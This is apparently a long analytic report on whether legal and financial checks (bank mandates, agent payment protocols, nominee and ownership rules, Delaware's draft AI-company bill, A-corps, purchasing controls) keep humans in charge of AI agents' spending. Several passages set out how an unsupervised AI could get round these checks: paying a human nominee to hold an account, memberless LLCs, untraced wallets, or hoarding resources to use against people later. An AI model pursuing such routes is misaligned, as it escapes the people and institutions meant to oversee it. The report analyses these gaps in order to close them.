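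These requirements barely affect ordinary purchasing, because buyers don't notarise orders for services such as cloud computing. They matter more for land and buildings, where the seller, rather than the buyer, typically signs the deed before a notary. However, a buyer who borrows against the property will usually sign the mortgage before a notary.

An AI system that directs a large construction project might therefore need a human signature on a few important days. The notary will check who the signer is and that they appear to be signing willingly, but it isn't the notary's job to ask who chose the site.

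### One order under a standing mandate

Suppose the example company is in the US and its owner sets up the arrangement on March 1. The remaining steps happen in the following order.

- **March 1.** The owner signs a resolution and a bank mandate. Together they allow payments of up to $10,000 each, provided that the AI agent's credential comes with the instruction. The bank offers a procedure in which a person confirms each payment. The owner refuses it, agrees in a record to accept payments that pass the simpler check, and logs off. *This is the last moment at which a human acts.*
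- **September 1, 10:00.** The AI agent finds that the company is short of computing. It compares three providers and orders $5,000 of capacity from one of them.
- **10:01.** The provider's system accepts the order. The two companies now have a contract that no person at either of them has seen.
- **10:02.** The AI agent sends a payment order. The bank's system checks the credential, the limit and the sanctions lists, and releases the money.

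In the six months between the owner's signature and this order, the AI agent has placed about 2,400 orders worth $12 million. The owner legally authorised all of them without choosing any.

A supervised firm's mandate might instead require an employee to release each payment, so the last human act would come shortly before the money leaves. How much control this adds depends on whether the employee examines the purchase or just approves every payment in the queue.

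The owner could also have stopped the arrangement at any time. A company's mandate normally stays in force until the company withdraws it, even if the person who signed it has stopped paying attention. After the withdrawal, the bank needs a reasonable opportunity to act. If that took a day, about 13 more orders would go through, worth around $65,000 in total. The owner would also have to tell regular suppliers, because they could otherwise keep relying on the AI agent's apparent authority.

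So the second premise holds only in the weaker sense that money in a bank moves under authority that some human granted at some point. This still limits AI systems, which can't give themselves a mandate, but it doesn't mean that a human decides what to buy.

### Making the delegation readable

A provider that receives an AI agent's order can't see what the owner allowed, which is a commercial problem as well as a safety problem. Goodwin regards disputes between users and the platforms that run their AI agents as the main unresolved legal risk. These disputes will depend on what the user said, how the AI agent interpreted it and what records exist. Merchants could also lose money, so several groups are working on ways to attach the owner's permission to the payment.

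Visa requires companies that provide payments by AI agents to register with it, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and keep records. EMVCo, which sets technical standards for card payments, is developing a way for merchants, card issuers and networks to see what a consumer authorised an AI agent to do. These parties don't routinely exchange this information, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

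I think the best argument for these projects comes from the old rule that a signing limit binds outsiders who know of it. If a seller's system receives a $9,000 order together with a $6,000 limit that used to be private, the seller will find it hard to argue that it reasonably believed the AI agent could spend $9,000.

**Signed mandates.** Fenwick's *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, another law firm's briefing, lists things that today's payment systems handle poorly, including proof that a user authorised a particular payment. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, is meant to supply that proof through mandates that the user signs cryptographically. In the version Google announced, a user who is present signs the exact basket and price. A user who will be absent signs conditions in advance, such as a maximum price and a deadline, and the AI agent may buy when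 it finds something that meets them.

A valid signature is strong evidence that somebody with the user's key approved these terms and that nobody has changed them since. Software can then check that a $5,000 order is below a $10,000 ceiling. Conditions that the user never thought to write down are much harder to check. In Goodwin's example, an AI agent books a connecting flight exactly as instructed but leaves the passenger one hour to clear customs and recheck bags.

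A mandate can also be very broad. "Buy whatever the business needs, up to $10,000 per order" would be a valid instruction. The signature would verify on all 2,400 orders, but it would prove only that the owner agreed to delegate the decisions, which was not in dispute.

**Know Your Agent** schemes apply KYC to software. They aim to establish which AI agent is making a payment, who operates it and on whose behalf it acts. Gong argues that a market needs ways to establish who authorised an action and what mandate constrained it, and to reconstruct the action afterwards. PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that the British financial regulator's planned framework will also cover the identity of AI agents, along with delegated authority, accountability and execution.

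This should help a seller tell a real customer's AI agent from an impostor, and give an investigator somewhere to start. It would be most useful against an AI system with no willing human behind it, provided sellers turned away software without credentials. For the example company, the credential would lead back to the same owner the bank identified when it opened the account, but it wouldn't show whether the owner had read an order since March.

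*Autonomy Under Law*, a November 2026 paper by Blycha and colleagues, argues that existing protocols can show that an AI agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person validly granted the authority. The paper proposes registering AI agents as legal objects tied to one or more identified legal persons. Each agent would carry a machine-readable legal instrument setting out its authority, and a system would evaluate every act against that instrument and the law in force at the time. The design also includes a "legal kill switch" to extinguish an agent's authority.

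This is more ambitious than a signed mandate. If it worked, it could block a purchase outside the AI agent's authority before it happened, even if the owner had withdrawn that authority only an hour earlier. It would also depend on wide adoption. The paper lists participants outside the framework as a limitation and empirical validation as an open question. People who don't want to answer for an AI system have the most reason to keep it out of the framework, so a voluntary register would probably miss the cases that worry people most.

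Compulsory registration would be a much stronger check on those systems, especially if sellers of computing and electricity had to enforce it. It would change little for the example company, because the owner could register the AI agent truthfully, give it a lawful and very broad instrument, and let it keep placing 400 orders a month.

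## Nominees: named people who do not control the money

Identity checks and signing rules both put a human name in the bank's records. The third premise is that this person controls the money, which is false when the person is a nominee. People have used nominees often enough that there is a good deal of evidence about how these arrangements get past checks and what happens when investigators find them. All of that evidence concerns people hiding behind other people, so it doesn't necessarily apply to software.

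### Lawful nominees and hidden ones

A *nominee director* sits on a company's board but follows someone else's instructions. A *nominee shareholder* is listed in the company's records as the owner of shares that belong to someone else. A *front person* poses as the owner of a business or account to hide who really owns it. A *money mule* receives money and passes it on for someone else, often through a personal account and sometimes without knowing where the money came from.

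Many nominees are lawful. When an investor buys listed shares through a broker, a nominee company often holds them, and everyone involved knows this. Nominees become a problem when they are used to hide the person they act for. FATF's standard allows nominee arrangements as long as countries prevent their misuse, for example by making nominees disclose whom they act for.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, describes one such case in *Corporate Transparency* (2026). The chief executive of a California financial firm pleaded guilty in 2020 to running an unlicensed money-transmitting business. He had directed other people to open accounts and send funds as nominees, which concealed his control over the business and the millions of dollars it moved. A passport check would probably have found nothing wrong, because a real person acting as a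 nominee can present a genuine passport.

Criminals often add a shell company, which exists on paper but has no staff or operations. If a nominee owns the shell company, an investigator has to get past both to find who controls the money.

### How often anonymous companies get through

Under international standards, firms that set up companies for clients should find out who those clients are. *Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, tested whether they do. According to a co-author's account on the Global Anticorruption Blog (2014), the researchers invented 21 customers and wrote to formation firms in their names to ask for an anonymous company. Some customers looked harmless, while others resembled corrupt officials, money launderers or terrorist financiers. The researchers sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries, according to the study's abstract.

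Of the firms' replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for no identity documents. AJPS's *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014) reports that firms in tax havens followed the rules significantly more often than firms in the rich countries of the OECD.

*Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) used data from 1,639 firms in 176 countries. Some of the emails mentioned international law, penalties or norms of good conduct, and others contained a placebo. The study again found that many firms were willing to break the rules and that OECD firms did worse. Across the project, reminding firms of the rules did not make them more likely to comply, which suggests that ignorance was not the main problem.

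These figures are old. The team sent its emails between March 2011 and July 2012, according to the appendices by Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014), and several countries have tightened their rules since then. The figures also describe email replies, not companies that were actually formed. A firm that asked for no identification in its first email might have asked for a passport before it took any money.

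But a firm passed the test if it asked for the right documents, which a nominee could have supplied. So even a firm with a perfect score might have sold a company to a hidden owner who sent a nominee to buy it.

The same three researchers later ran a similar experiment on banks. They emailed banks around the world on behalf of companies that wanted an account, and varied how risky the companies looked. The banks' answers depended surprisingly little on the risk. This suggests that banks do not reliably single out suspicious companies at first contact. It is weaker evidence about which accounts they would open, because most of their checks come after they answer an email.

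### How the US emptied its ownership register

A government can make nominees harder to use by keeping its own list of who owns each company. Banks and investigators can then check what a customer tells them against the list. In 2021 the US passed the Corporate Transparency Act to create such a list, and FinCEN began collecting reports in January 2024.

In March 2025, FinCEN exempted every company formed in the US, and every US person who owns a foreign company, from beneficial ownership reporting. A rule that took effect on August 14, 2026 made the exemption permanent, according to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, 2026). Foreign companies that register to do business in the US must still report, but only their non-US owners. A US company is exempt even if foreigners ultimately own it (Mondaq, 2026).

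The original rule covered about 32.5 million companies, and more than 99% of them no longer have to report. Estimates of how many still do vary widely. GAO's May report cites FinCEN's expectation of about 20,000 in the first year after the change, while GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026), published in June, gives about 124,000. If the example company is American, its owner has nothing to report to FinCEN, but the bank still has to ask about ownership when the company opens its first account.

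FinCEN also plans to delete what US persons have already reported. It had received about 15 million reports from domestic companies before the exemption, according to *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026), and has asked the National Archives for authority to dispose of them. FinCEN cites privacy, information security and public trust. These are serious concerns, because a database of millions of home addresses is a target for theft, and most of the people in it run small, honest businesses.

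State records often don't show who owns a company. GAO notes that 30 states require the name and address of a limited liability company's members, who own it, or its managers. A manager needn't be an owner, so a company can satisfy many of these rules without naming its owners. Delaware requires neither name, though the agent who registers a company there must take steps to verify the customer's identity. Most states don't collect the names of a corporation's shareholders.

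### What the register might have caught

Almost nobody had used the register by the time FinCEN cut it back. Only six federal law enforcement agencies got access in the pilot phase, and three of them have since left. Their monthly searches rose until September 2024, fell sharply in October and mostly stayed low through March 2026, according to GAO's June report. FinCEN blames the drop on lawsuits, changes to the programme and the 2025 exemption. But the court rulings that paused the reporting deadlines came in December 2024 and January 2025, so they can't explain why searches fell in October.

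A register also contains only what companies report. Pycraft quotes FATF's finding that nobody checks the information companies submit to FinCEN. A company prepared to lie could have reported its nominee as the owner. But it would have had to file a false report with the federal government, which is a crime if done wilfully. With the company's consent, a bank could also have compared that report with what the company told the bank.

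In May, GAO recommended that Treasury find ways to fill the gap in information about who owns companies. FinCEN, a Treasury bureau, disagreed. It thinks reports from domestic companies aren't useful enough to justify the burden, and that banks' customer checks reduce the risk. GAO replied that banks don't collect ownership information when a company is formed, and that some transactions don't go through a firm that has to collect it. The American Bankers Association has said that banks can't carry the whole burden of identifying the owners of risky companies, according to ABA Banking Journal (2026).

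I find GAO's position more convincing, because Treasury is relying on banks to know who owns American companies, and the banks can mostly accept what the companies tell them.

FATF's grades for the US have followed the rule changes. In March 2024, FATF's *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024) raised the US from "non compliant" to "largely compliant" on the transparency of company ownership. FATF's new evaluation, published on December 1, 2026, lowers that grade to "partially compliant". FATF also grades how well a country's measures work in practice, and it rated the US "low" for ownership transparency, the bottom grade and the same as in 2016.

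The rest of the evaluation is much more favorable. The US scored high or substantial on nine of the 11 measures of effectiveness, and FATF's president called the system robust and in many respects world-leading, according to the newspaper ABC Color. US authorities can identify hidden owners in complex investigations, but Pycraft reports that scattered records and slow access make it harder for them to do so systematically. FATF also found that US lawyers, accountants and company-formation firms are still not subject to comprehensive AML duties. The US has three years to complete a list of reforms that includes ending the exemption for US persons.

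American investigators can often find the person behind a nominee once they have a reason to look, but they are much less likely to notice that someone is a nominee.

### Canada's registers

By contrast, FATF found in September 2026 that Canada had "considerably advanced" its ownership rules since 2016, and that authorities can generally get ownership information in good time, according to Legal 500's *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026). The federal government and Québec now have registers of corporate beneficial owners. None of Canada's effectiveness grades was "low".

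But a federal register covers only companies formed under federal law, and few provinces have their own. Verification and penalties also vary from place to place. FATF wants a national framework, starting with Ontario and Alberta. It graded both Canada and the US "partially compliant" for their written rules on company ownership.

A Canadian version of the example company could report its owner truthfully to the federal register every year. An investigator could use the entry to find out who owned the company, but the entry, like a US bank's file, would not mention the AI agent.

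### Americans who fronted for North Korean workers

Since about 2020, North Korea has earned money by placing its software workers in remote jobs at Western companies. Sanctions forbid US companies from employing them, so the workers need someone in the US to lend a name, an address or a bank account. The US Department of Justice has prosecuted several of these helpers, and the cases are among the best evidence of what happens when a hidden party recruits nominees.

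The largest case to reach sentencing by mid-2025 was that of Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman who helped North Korean workers pose as Americans at 309 US companies from October 2020 to October 2023. The workers used the stolen identities of 68 people, and the companies paid more than $17 million for their work. Chapman kept the workers' computers at her home and received their wages in her own accounts, so she was closer to a money mule than a nominee employee. In July 2025 a court sentenced her to 102 months in prison.

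That comes to about $470,000 a month, roughly a quarter of what the example company spends. The money was spread over hundreds of payrolls, so no employer saw anything close to the total. The court ordered Chapman to forfeit about $285,000 meant for the North Koreans and to pay a further $177,000. Together these are less than 3% of the total, so most of the money was presumably out of reach by the time anybody traced it.

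Other helpers used their own names. In November 2025 three US men, one of them a soldier on active duty at the time, pleaded guilty to letting overseas workers use their identities to get jobs between 2019 and 2022. Employers paid about $1.28 million in salaries, and the three men received about 5% of it. The soldier got at least $51,000, and the other two got about $3,500 and $4,500.

A Maryland man attended a job interview himself. The chief executive of one employer checked his driving licence and passport on a video call, and both were genuine. The check correctly identified him as an American citizen, but it could not establish who would do the work. At least 13 companies hired him between 2021 and 2024 and paid him more than $970,000 for software work that people overseas were doing. In December 2025, a court sentenced him to 15 months in prison.

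In these cases, investigators found the fronts, worked out whom they were fronting for and sent some of them to prison. But each scheme lasted about three years, and the people who lent their names were paid little. Prosecutions also cover only the fronts that were found, so we can't use them to estimate what share of such schemes fail.

Investigators also had advantages here that they might not have with an AI system. The employers were victims and had reason to complain. The people whose identities had been stolen also had reason to complain once they received tax bills for wages they had never earned. The US government was already looking for North Korean revenue. An AI system that paid its suppliers on time with lawfully earned money would give nobody an obvious reason to complain.

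### Is the owner a nominee for the AI agent?

If the owner of the example company follows every recommendation the AI agent makes, the owner looks to outsiders much like a nominee director taking instructions.

If the adviser were human, the law might well treat it as controlling the company. Under UK company law, a *shadow director* is a person whose instructions the directors are accustomed to follow, though giving professional advice alone doesn't make someone one. The US Corporate Transparency Act likewise treats anyone who exercises substantial control over a company as a beneficial owner, even if they hold no shares. A relative who chose all 400 of the company's orders every month might be a shadow director in the UK, and would at least raise the question of who was really running the business.

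None of these rules apply to the AI agent, because each concerns a person and software isn't a legal person. The owner isn't a nominee, because they receive the profits, bear the losses, can overrule the AI agent at any time and aren't acting for anyone else.

The third premise therefore contains two claims, that nobody is hiding behind the named human and that the named human makes the decisions. Nominee rules test the first and more or less assume the second. That was reasonable when every decision had to come from a person, because if the named owner wasn't deciding, somebody else was, and investigators could look for them. With an AI agent, the named owner may not be making the decisions even though nobody is hiding behind them.

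The law would be easier to apply if a third party were secretly steering the AI agent, say by tampering with it so that it favoured one supplier. That party is a person, possibly the one in real control, and the owner may be a victim. I doubt that a court would treat an ordinary developer of an AI agent as a shadow director. A company can be a shadow director, but selling the same advice-giving software to thousands of businesses is very different from instructing one board.

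### Someone paid to hold the account

Suppose a person is paid to open a bank account and lets an AI agent spend from it. The legal position depends mostly on whether another human controls the agent.

If a human runs the AI agent and benefits from the money, this is an ordinary nominee arrangement, and that human is the true owner of the account for the purposes of AML law. The agent's involvement is no defence for the owner or the account holder. A holder who told the bank that the money and the business were their own may have committed a crime, since knowingly lying to a bank to influence its decision is an offence in the US. If the money came from crime, the holder may also be guilty of money laundering.

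An AI system with no willing human behind it might also recruit someone to hold an account for it. This case is unusual because a nominee acts for another person, and here there isn't one. A court would probably first look for a human with a claim to the money, such as whoever launched the system or supplied its first funds. If nobody had a better claim than the account holder, the court might well conclude that the money belongs to the holder, even though they took on the account as a front.

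The holder could empty or close the account, and the AI system couldn't sue to get the money back. The system would depend on somebody who had already shown they were willing to deceive a bank for a fee.

That deserves little weight, though. The North Korean workers couldn't have sued their American helpers either, since no US court would enforce such a bargain, and Chapman's arrangement still ran for three years. A regular fee was apparently enough to keep it going. Some helpers also seem to have known little about the people they worked for except that they were overseas, and someone who doesn't ask which country a worker is in may not ask whether the worker is human.

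The holder could also tell the bank that an AI system will be spending the money. There would then be no lie to prosecute, but the bank would probably refuse the account once it learned that no human controlled the system.

The law on nominees is therefore a real obstacle for an AI system that no human will take responsibility for. The system has to find someone willing to risk prison and keep that person willing for as long as it wants to spend, even though they might take the money. The prosecutions suggest that such people exist and don't charge much, so the obstacle is far from absolute, but investigators can find nominees, question them and turn them into witnesses.

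The same law adds almost nothing in the other two situations. A supervised firm doesn't need a front. Prosecutors can punish someone for pretending to own a business, but the owner of the example company is its true owner and is already answerable for what it does. That owner commits no offence by taking the AI agent's advice 400 times a month without paying attention.

A nominee can also act for a company because, unlike software, a company is a legal person. If an AI agent managed the company that paid the account holder, the company would be the legal principal, and the bank would have to ask who owned that company.

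## Companies managed by an AI agent

The companies described so far all had a human owner, though some were hidden behind a nominee. US company law already requires owners to do very little, and lawyers have argued for more than a decade about whether it would allow a company to continue with no owner at all. Delaware is now considering a type of company designed to be managed by an AI agent.

### What an owner has to do today

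Meow, which offers business bank accounts, lets a customer's AI agent handle most of the application. According to Meow's *Business Banking Account for an LLC*, the agent signs up and retrieves the verification code from an email inbox. It then sends a link to the applicant company's beneficial owner, who enters a Social Security number, photographs a driving licence and takes a selfie. Meow describes this as the only step that needs a human.

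Meow's *Form Your LLC in Claude* describes Anthropic's AI model Claude filing the papers for a Delaware limited liability company (LLC) and then applying for the company's tax number. Again, the owner's identity check was the only human step. Meow sells the product it describes, but its accounts are consistent with the customer identification rules, which don't require the owner to fill in the form.

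BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026) reports that on May 1 an AI agent called Manfred applied for and received an employer identification number (EIN), a US company's tax number. Manfred also opened an insured bank account in its company's name and set up a crypto wallet, and no human signed the founding documents. Claw Times quotes Manfred's developer, Justice Conder of ClawBank, as saying that, to ClawBank's knowledge, no AI agent had formed its own corporation unaided before.

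The story doesn't show that a company can do without a human. Creating a company requires a filing with a state, not just an EIN. The EIN form must name a "responsible party", and for a private company the tax authority accepts only a human with a taxpayer number. BlockEden.xyz doesn't say who that was, and the bank account raises the same question. Conder is the obvious candidate in both cases, but the reports don't establish it. If the bank followed the rules, it has a person's name on file, and Manfred's company is an ordinary one for which software did the paperwork.

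### Could the owner leave?

In *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015), the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that existing statutes might let a limited liability company (LLC) carry on with no human in it. Corporations, by contrast, need directors, and Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) note in *How to Count AIs* that Delaware requires those directors to be natural persons. LLCs have no such requirement, and their owners, called members, can set almost any rules they like in an operating agreement.

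Bayern argues that a program can effectively own property and make contracts through an LLC, although no law recognises the program as a person. Someone forms the LLC, becomes its only member, adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever the program decides, and then resigns. The company can still own property and make contracts after the resignation.

The resignation is the weak point because, under the model LLC statute that a number of states have adopted, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern treats this rule as a default that the operating agreement can override, because it isn't on the statute's list of provisions an agreement can't change. In another version of the idea, two LLCs own each other, so neither ever lacks a member.

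There are good reasons to doubt that a court would accept this. An operating agreement is by definition an agreement of the members, so it is unclear whether one can survive when the company has no members. A court might also refuse to read a statute as giving software control of property when the legislature never considered the possibility. Bayern argued in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) that objections of this kind don't describe the law as it stands. No court seems to have decided the question. The answer may also differ between states, since Delaware's ordinary LLC statute dissolves a company that has lost its last member unless somebody joins in time. A legislature that disliked Bayern's answer could change the law with a one-sentence amendment.

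Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted much of Bayern's reading and found it alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki predicted that companies controlled by software would do best in crime and terrorism, where they have the greatest advantage over companies whose controllers can go to prison. LoPucki also doubted that governments could stop them. Governments often don't know who controls the companies they register, and a company can move elsewhere if the law becomes unfavorable. States also compete for registrations, which makes them reluctant to refuse any.

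The point about ignorance has held up well, since researchers easily found firms willing to sell anonymous companies and little is left of the US ownership register. But a company with no members and no human manager would be harder to run than to register, because it has nobody to name when a bank applies the control test. It would have to rely on a person who lied to the bank about controlling it, or keep its money in a self-hosted wallet and buy from sellers who don't check who their customers are.

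### Delaware's draft

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated June 2, would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC), with exactly one member, its owner, and an AI agent as its manager. The draft defines an AI agent as software that makes autonomous decisions and acts on predetermined goals "without routine human supervision or intervention", so an owner who doesn't read the agent's orders would be using the company as intended.

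An AIC's member can be an individual or a Delaware corporation, LLC, partnership or trust. At first, AICs could exist only within a supervised trial, and only Delaware entities could apply for it, so a person who wanted to take part would have to form an ordinary company to act as the member. The member designates a human "member representative" to act for it. One AIC can't be the member of another, but the draft has no rule about who owns the entity that serves as the member.

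An AIC with no member dissolves, and its operating agreement can't override this. That rules out the step on which Bayern's argument depends.

**Authority.** The AI agent would be the AIC's legal agent, with power to run its business. Owning the AIC would not in itself make the member its agent. If the member phoned a supplier and ordered a server, the supplier would need some other ground for holding the AIC to the order. The AI agent could place the same order as part of its job. This arrangement would be almost the opposite of the premise that only authorised humans can commit a company's money.

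The member would keep more basic powers, including choosing the AI agent, changing its training, reading all the company's records and dissolving the company. If the AIC lost its AI agent, the member would have to run the business and appoint another agent within 30 days. Fortune (2026), in an announcement co-written by Delaware's Secretary of State, describes an AIC as able to sue at the AI agent's direction, but in the June draft only the member can sue to enforce the company's rights.

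The Secretary of State would set a minimum capital amount. The AIC would need at least that much in cash or short-term securities, and its total assets would have to exceed its debts by more than that amount. It would also need to be able to pay its debts on time and have enough capital for its business.

Suppose the minimum is $500,000 and an AIC has $1 million in cash, no other assets and $300,000 of debt. Its assets must stay above $800,000. If it had no income and spent $5,000 per order on computing that it used up immediately, it would have $805,000 left after 39 orders, and the 40th would break the rule. At the example company's pace, it would reach the 40th order in about three days.

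The rule would require the member to put in more money, but it wouldn't block the 40th payment. A creditor could enforce that requirement, and a court could also dissolve the company.

**Liability.** As is usual for an LLC, the member wouldn't owe the AIC's debts merely because it owns the company. The draft also protects the member from the argument that the AIC was acting as its agent or instrument, provided the AIC was adequately capitalised at the time. The member would still be liable for using the AIC to commit fraud or wilfully break the law. The member would also be liable for causing or allowing business outside the company's stated purpose if it knew, or should have known, about it.

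The AIC also couldn't easily plead ignorance, because the draft presumes that the company knows whatever its AI agent knows or can derive from its training, and that the agent intended the foreseeable results of its actions.

A committee that includes the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of the state's Supreme Court, or people they designate, would decide who could take part in the trial. It could exempt participants from particular state rules. Each test would have to finish within 24 months. Applicants would have to swear that they can terminate the AI agent when the test ends, or sooner if the state suspends or revokes their participation. The Secretary of State's office could order an AIC dissolved as soon as it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

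Before dealing with a counterparty, the AIC would have to disclose which company is behind it, what liability protections apply, that the test is temporary and where to complain. The draft defines a counterparty as an entity, which excludes individuals, and allows tests only with counterparties. Read literally, the draft would bar an AIC in the trial from trading with private consumers.

The AI agent would have to document every action it took in a signed record. The public wouldn't see most of this, because records that participants submit to the state would be exempt from disclosure. Officials could still share them with other regulators and with grand juries. The certificate of formation would be public. It names the member, describes the business and discloses that an AI agent runs it, which is more than an ordinary Delaware LLC has to disclose.

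### Where the proposal stands

Nobody had introduced the draft in the legislature as of November 19, according to Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026). Lawmakers are expected to consider it in 2027, according to WHYY's *Del. idea for AI-run companies draws eye of powerful congressional committee*.

On October 26 James Comer, the Republican chair of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer asking him to provide by November 9 all the state's documents on the proposal. Comer is concerned that the proposal could shield AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts. Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) reports that Meyer pointed to the approaching election and planned to wait for political tensions to ease.

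Frank Burns, a Democratic state representative, thinks the liability protection would encourage the use of riskier AI models, and that the aim is to bring in more money from company registrations. If Burns is right about the motive, this is the competition between states that LoPucki worried about, although the draft rules out memberless companies, which worried LoPucki most. Christopher Bruner, a business law professor at the University of Georgia, told WHYY that there is no overall plan for dealing with harm from companies governed by AI.

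The liability protection seems less generous than some of this criticism suggests. Owners of ordinary LLCs already have most of it, without having to meet a capital test that their creditors can enforce. But the protection against claims based on agency is an addition, and it would matter most when an AI agent had done something nobody told it to do.

### Companies that make AI agents answerable

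Arbel and colleagues propose a similar company, mainly as a way to find out which AI system did what. Their paper opens with a story in which a household's AI model tries to improve the internet connection. It launches 17 copies of itself and works with models from several other companies, and the home network ends up connecting through a defence contractor's network. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the programs no longer exist, and nobody can say which of the rest was responsible.

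The paper distinguishes *thin* from *thick* identification. Thin identification ties each act by an AI agent to a human, much as KYC ties a payment to a customer. Thick identification tells AI agents apart from one another, so that a penalty falls on the agent whose goals it will set back. Counting programs isn't enough to tell agents apart, because 17 copies may share one goal or have 17 conflicting ones.

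Humans would own the proposed "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, and their names would be on the public record. AI systems would run the company, which could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The law would treat an act as the company's only if it carried a digital certificate. An AI manager with the master key could give other AI systems limited tokens, such as permission to make purchases of up to $100. A public registry could record such limits, and a seller's computer would check them before accepting an order.

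This would remove much of the uncertainty about who can commit a company. The A-corp couldn't disown an order placed with a valid key, and a seller couldn't claim not to have known about a limit in the registry. But the human owner gives the master key to an AI manager, which can then do anything the law allows, and in the paper's examples the manager sets the smaller limits. Unless the owner or the law also limits the manager, the registry will only show that the manager may spend everything the company has.

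Thick identification relies on an AI agent's incentive to protect its resources. An agent needs computing power for almost any goal, and under the proposal it would hold resources through an A-corp. It could lose them if it shared the master key with an AI system that had different goals, so it would have reason to be careful. Careless A-corps would go broke. According to Arbel and colleagues, the survivors would act like single agents with consistent goals, and fines would deter them as they deter ordinary firms.

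This economic reasoning is plausible but untested. It also applies poorly to the criminal companies that LoPucki described, because a fine does little to deter a company that has already spent its money. Any further deterrence would have to come from the human owner's liability, which Arbel and colleagues would limit by default.

The paper argues that voluntary adoption probably won't be enough, because accident victims don't choose which AI system injures them, and some buyers and sellers would rather not know whom they are dealing with. It therefore proposes eventually requiring AI agents to use A-corps for significant public activity, and requiring businesses to check the agents' credentials. A business that didn't check might share the liability.

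### Would A-corps help AI systems gather resources?

A-corps would give AI systems a lawful way to build up money and computing power. A system whose goals conflict with people's could behave well for years, then use that money and computing power against them.

Arbel and colleagues reply that such a system would seek resources even without A-corps, but less visibly. If a registered company held the assets, authorities could confiscate them or close the company. A dependable lawful income would also make breaking the law less attractive, and other A-corps that profited from a stable legal order would have reason to help defend it. They answer the related worry about gradual disempowerment by asking what the alternative is, since the gains from automation have to go somewhere, and by pointing out that governments can tax A-corps and voters can restrict them.

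The reply's strongest point is that registered companies are more visible to the state. A state can seize a registered company's bank balance more easily than coins in a wallet it doesn't know about. A copy of an AI system that had escaped its operators would also find it hard to buy computing power if sellers preferred registered customers they could sue.

Confiscation is a weaker answer, because courts generally need a debt or a violation before they take a company's property. An A-corp that grew rich lawfully might own a great deal of computing power before anyone had grounds to act. Arbel and colleagues also suggest that an owner might let the AI systems spend part of the company's assets on their own goals, as a kind of salary. The owner would have agreed to this arrangement, but no human would choose the purchases or their purpose.

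### Opening a bank account

An AIC could probably open a US bank account under the current rules. Delaware can't exempt it from federal customer checks, but it would be a company created by a public filing, so the bank could identify it like any other company. For the ownership test, the bank would identify the individuals who own the company through its member.

The control test would be harder to apply, because it calls for an individual and the AIC's manager is software. The bank would probably accept the member representative or a senior official of the member, since the member can dissolve the AIC and choose its AI agent. A cautious bank might object that this person doesn't run the business. The rules don't settle whether this person qualifies, and the bank could refuse to open an account.

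An A-corp would have the same difficulty with the control test, but its human owners would be easier to find because their names would be public.

The capital rule would also make it hard for an AIC to avoid banks altogether. The draft counts money, currency and deposit balances as cash, and allows some short-term securities. Stablecoins in a self-hosted wallet probably wouldn't qualify, so an AIC that kept all its funds in such a wallet would likely break the rule.

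### More constrained, or more visible?

If the owner of the example company moved the business into an AIC, the AI agent could keep placing 400 orders a month. The draft has no spending cap, and nobody would have to approve a purchase or read the records. Suppliers would learn that they were dealing with an AI agent, but few would mind if it paid on time.

The company would have to keep its capital above the minimum and stay within its stated purpose, and a state official could shut it down. The owner would have some reason to check what the AI agent was doing, because the owner could be liable for allowing business outside that purpose. But "buying computing and selling services that use it" might be an acceptable purpose, and it would cover nearly everything the example company buys.

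The owner also does not need to apply to join the Delaware trial, because an ordinary LLC can already let an AI agent choose and pay for everything without meeting a capital test or swearing that somebody can turn the agent off. The trial would therefore constrain only people who volunteered for it, presumably because they wanted the liability protection or an exemption from some state rule.

A compulsory A-corp would have a much wider effect. An AI system couldn't lawfully get one without a human willing to back it, and sellers who faced liability would have a reason to refuse its orders. The example company would register truthfully, and its orders would carry a valid certificate. Investigators could then trace each order to the AI agent that placed it and the human who owned the company, but that human still wouldn't have chosen the order.

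## Procurement approvals and rubber-stamp approvers

The fourth premise is that somebody examines each purchase beforehand and could refuse it. An order can be traced to a company's owner even if nobody did this. Most companies rely on a purchasing policy to require the review. The policy works if approvers look at what they are approving, and there is plenty of evidence about how often they fail to.

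### What purchasing controls catch

In a firm with a finance department, an employee asks to buy something and a manager approves the request. The firm sends the supplier a purchase order, which states the goods, the quantity and the price. Somebody records what arrives. When the invoice comes, the accounts staff compare it with the order and the delivery record, and pay if all three agree. Each control deals with a particular kind of trouble:

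- The *purchase order* fixes the terms in advance, so an employee can't buy things without leaving a record and a supplier can't raise the price later.
- *Approval thresholds* send larger purchases to more senior people. They catch expensive mistakes without making the finance director read every order for printer paper.
- *Separation of duties* gives ordering, receiving and paying to different people. A clerk who did all three could invent a supplier and pay it.
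- *Three-way matching* compares the order, the delivery record and the invoice. If a company orders 100 chairs, receives 80 and gets a bill for 100, the match catches the missing 20.

Most of these controls are designed to guard against dishonest or careless people. Suppose the example company's AI agent buys $5,000 of cloud computing that the company doesn't need. The order, the capacity supplied and the invoice all match, because matching checks whether the company got what it ordered, not whether it needed it.

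Separation of duties might still help. A company could have one AI agent place orders, a second confirm deliveries and a third release payments, so that a fraudster who hijacked one of them couldn't easily pay a fake supplier. But if all three run on the same model, they may well make the same mistake about what the company needs, and their agreement would then add little assurance beyond a single agent's approval.

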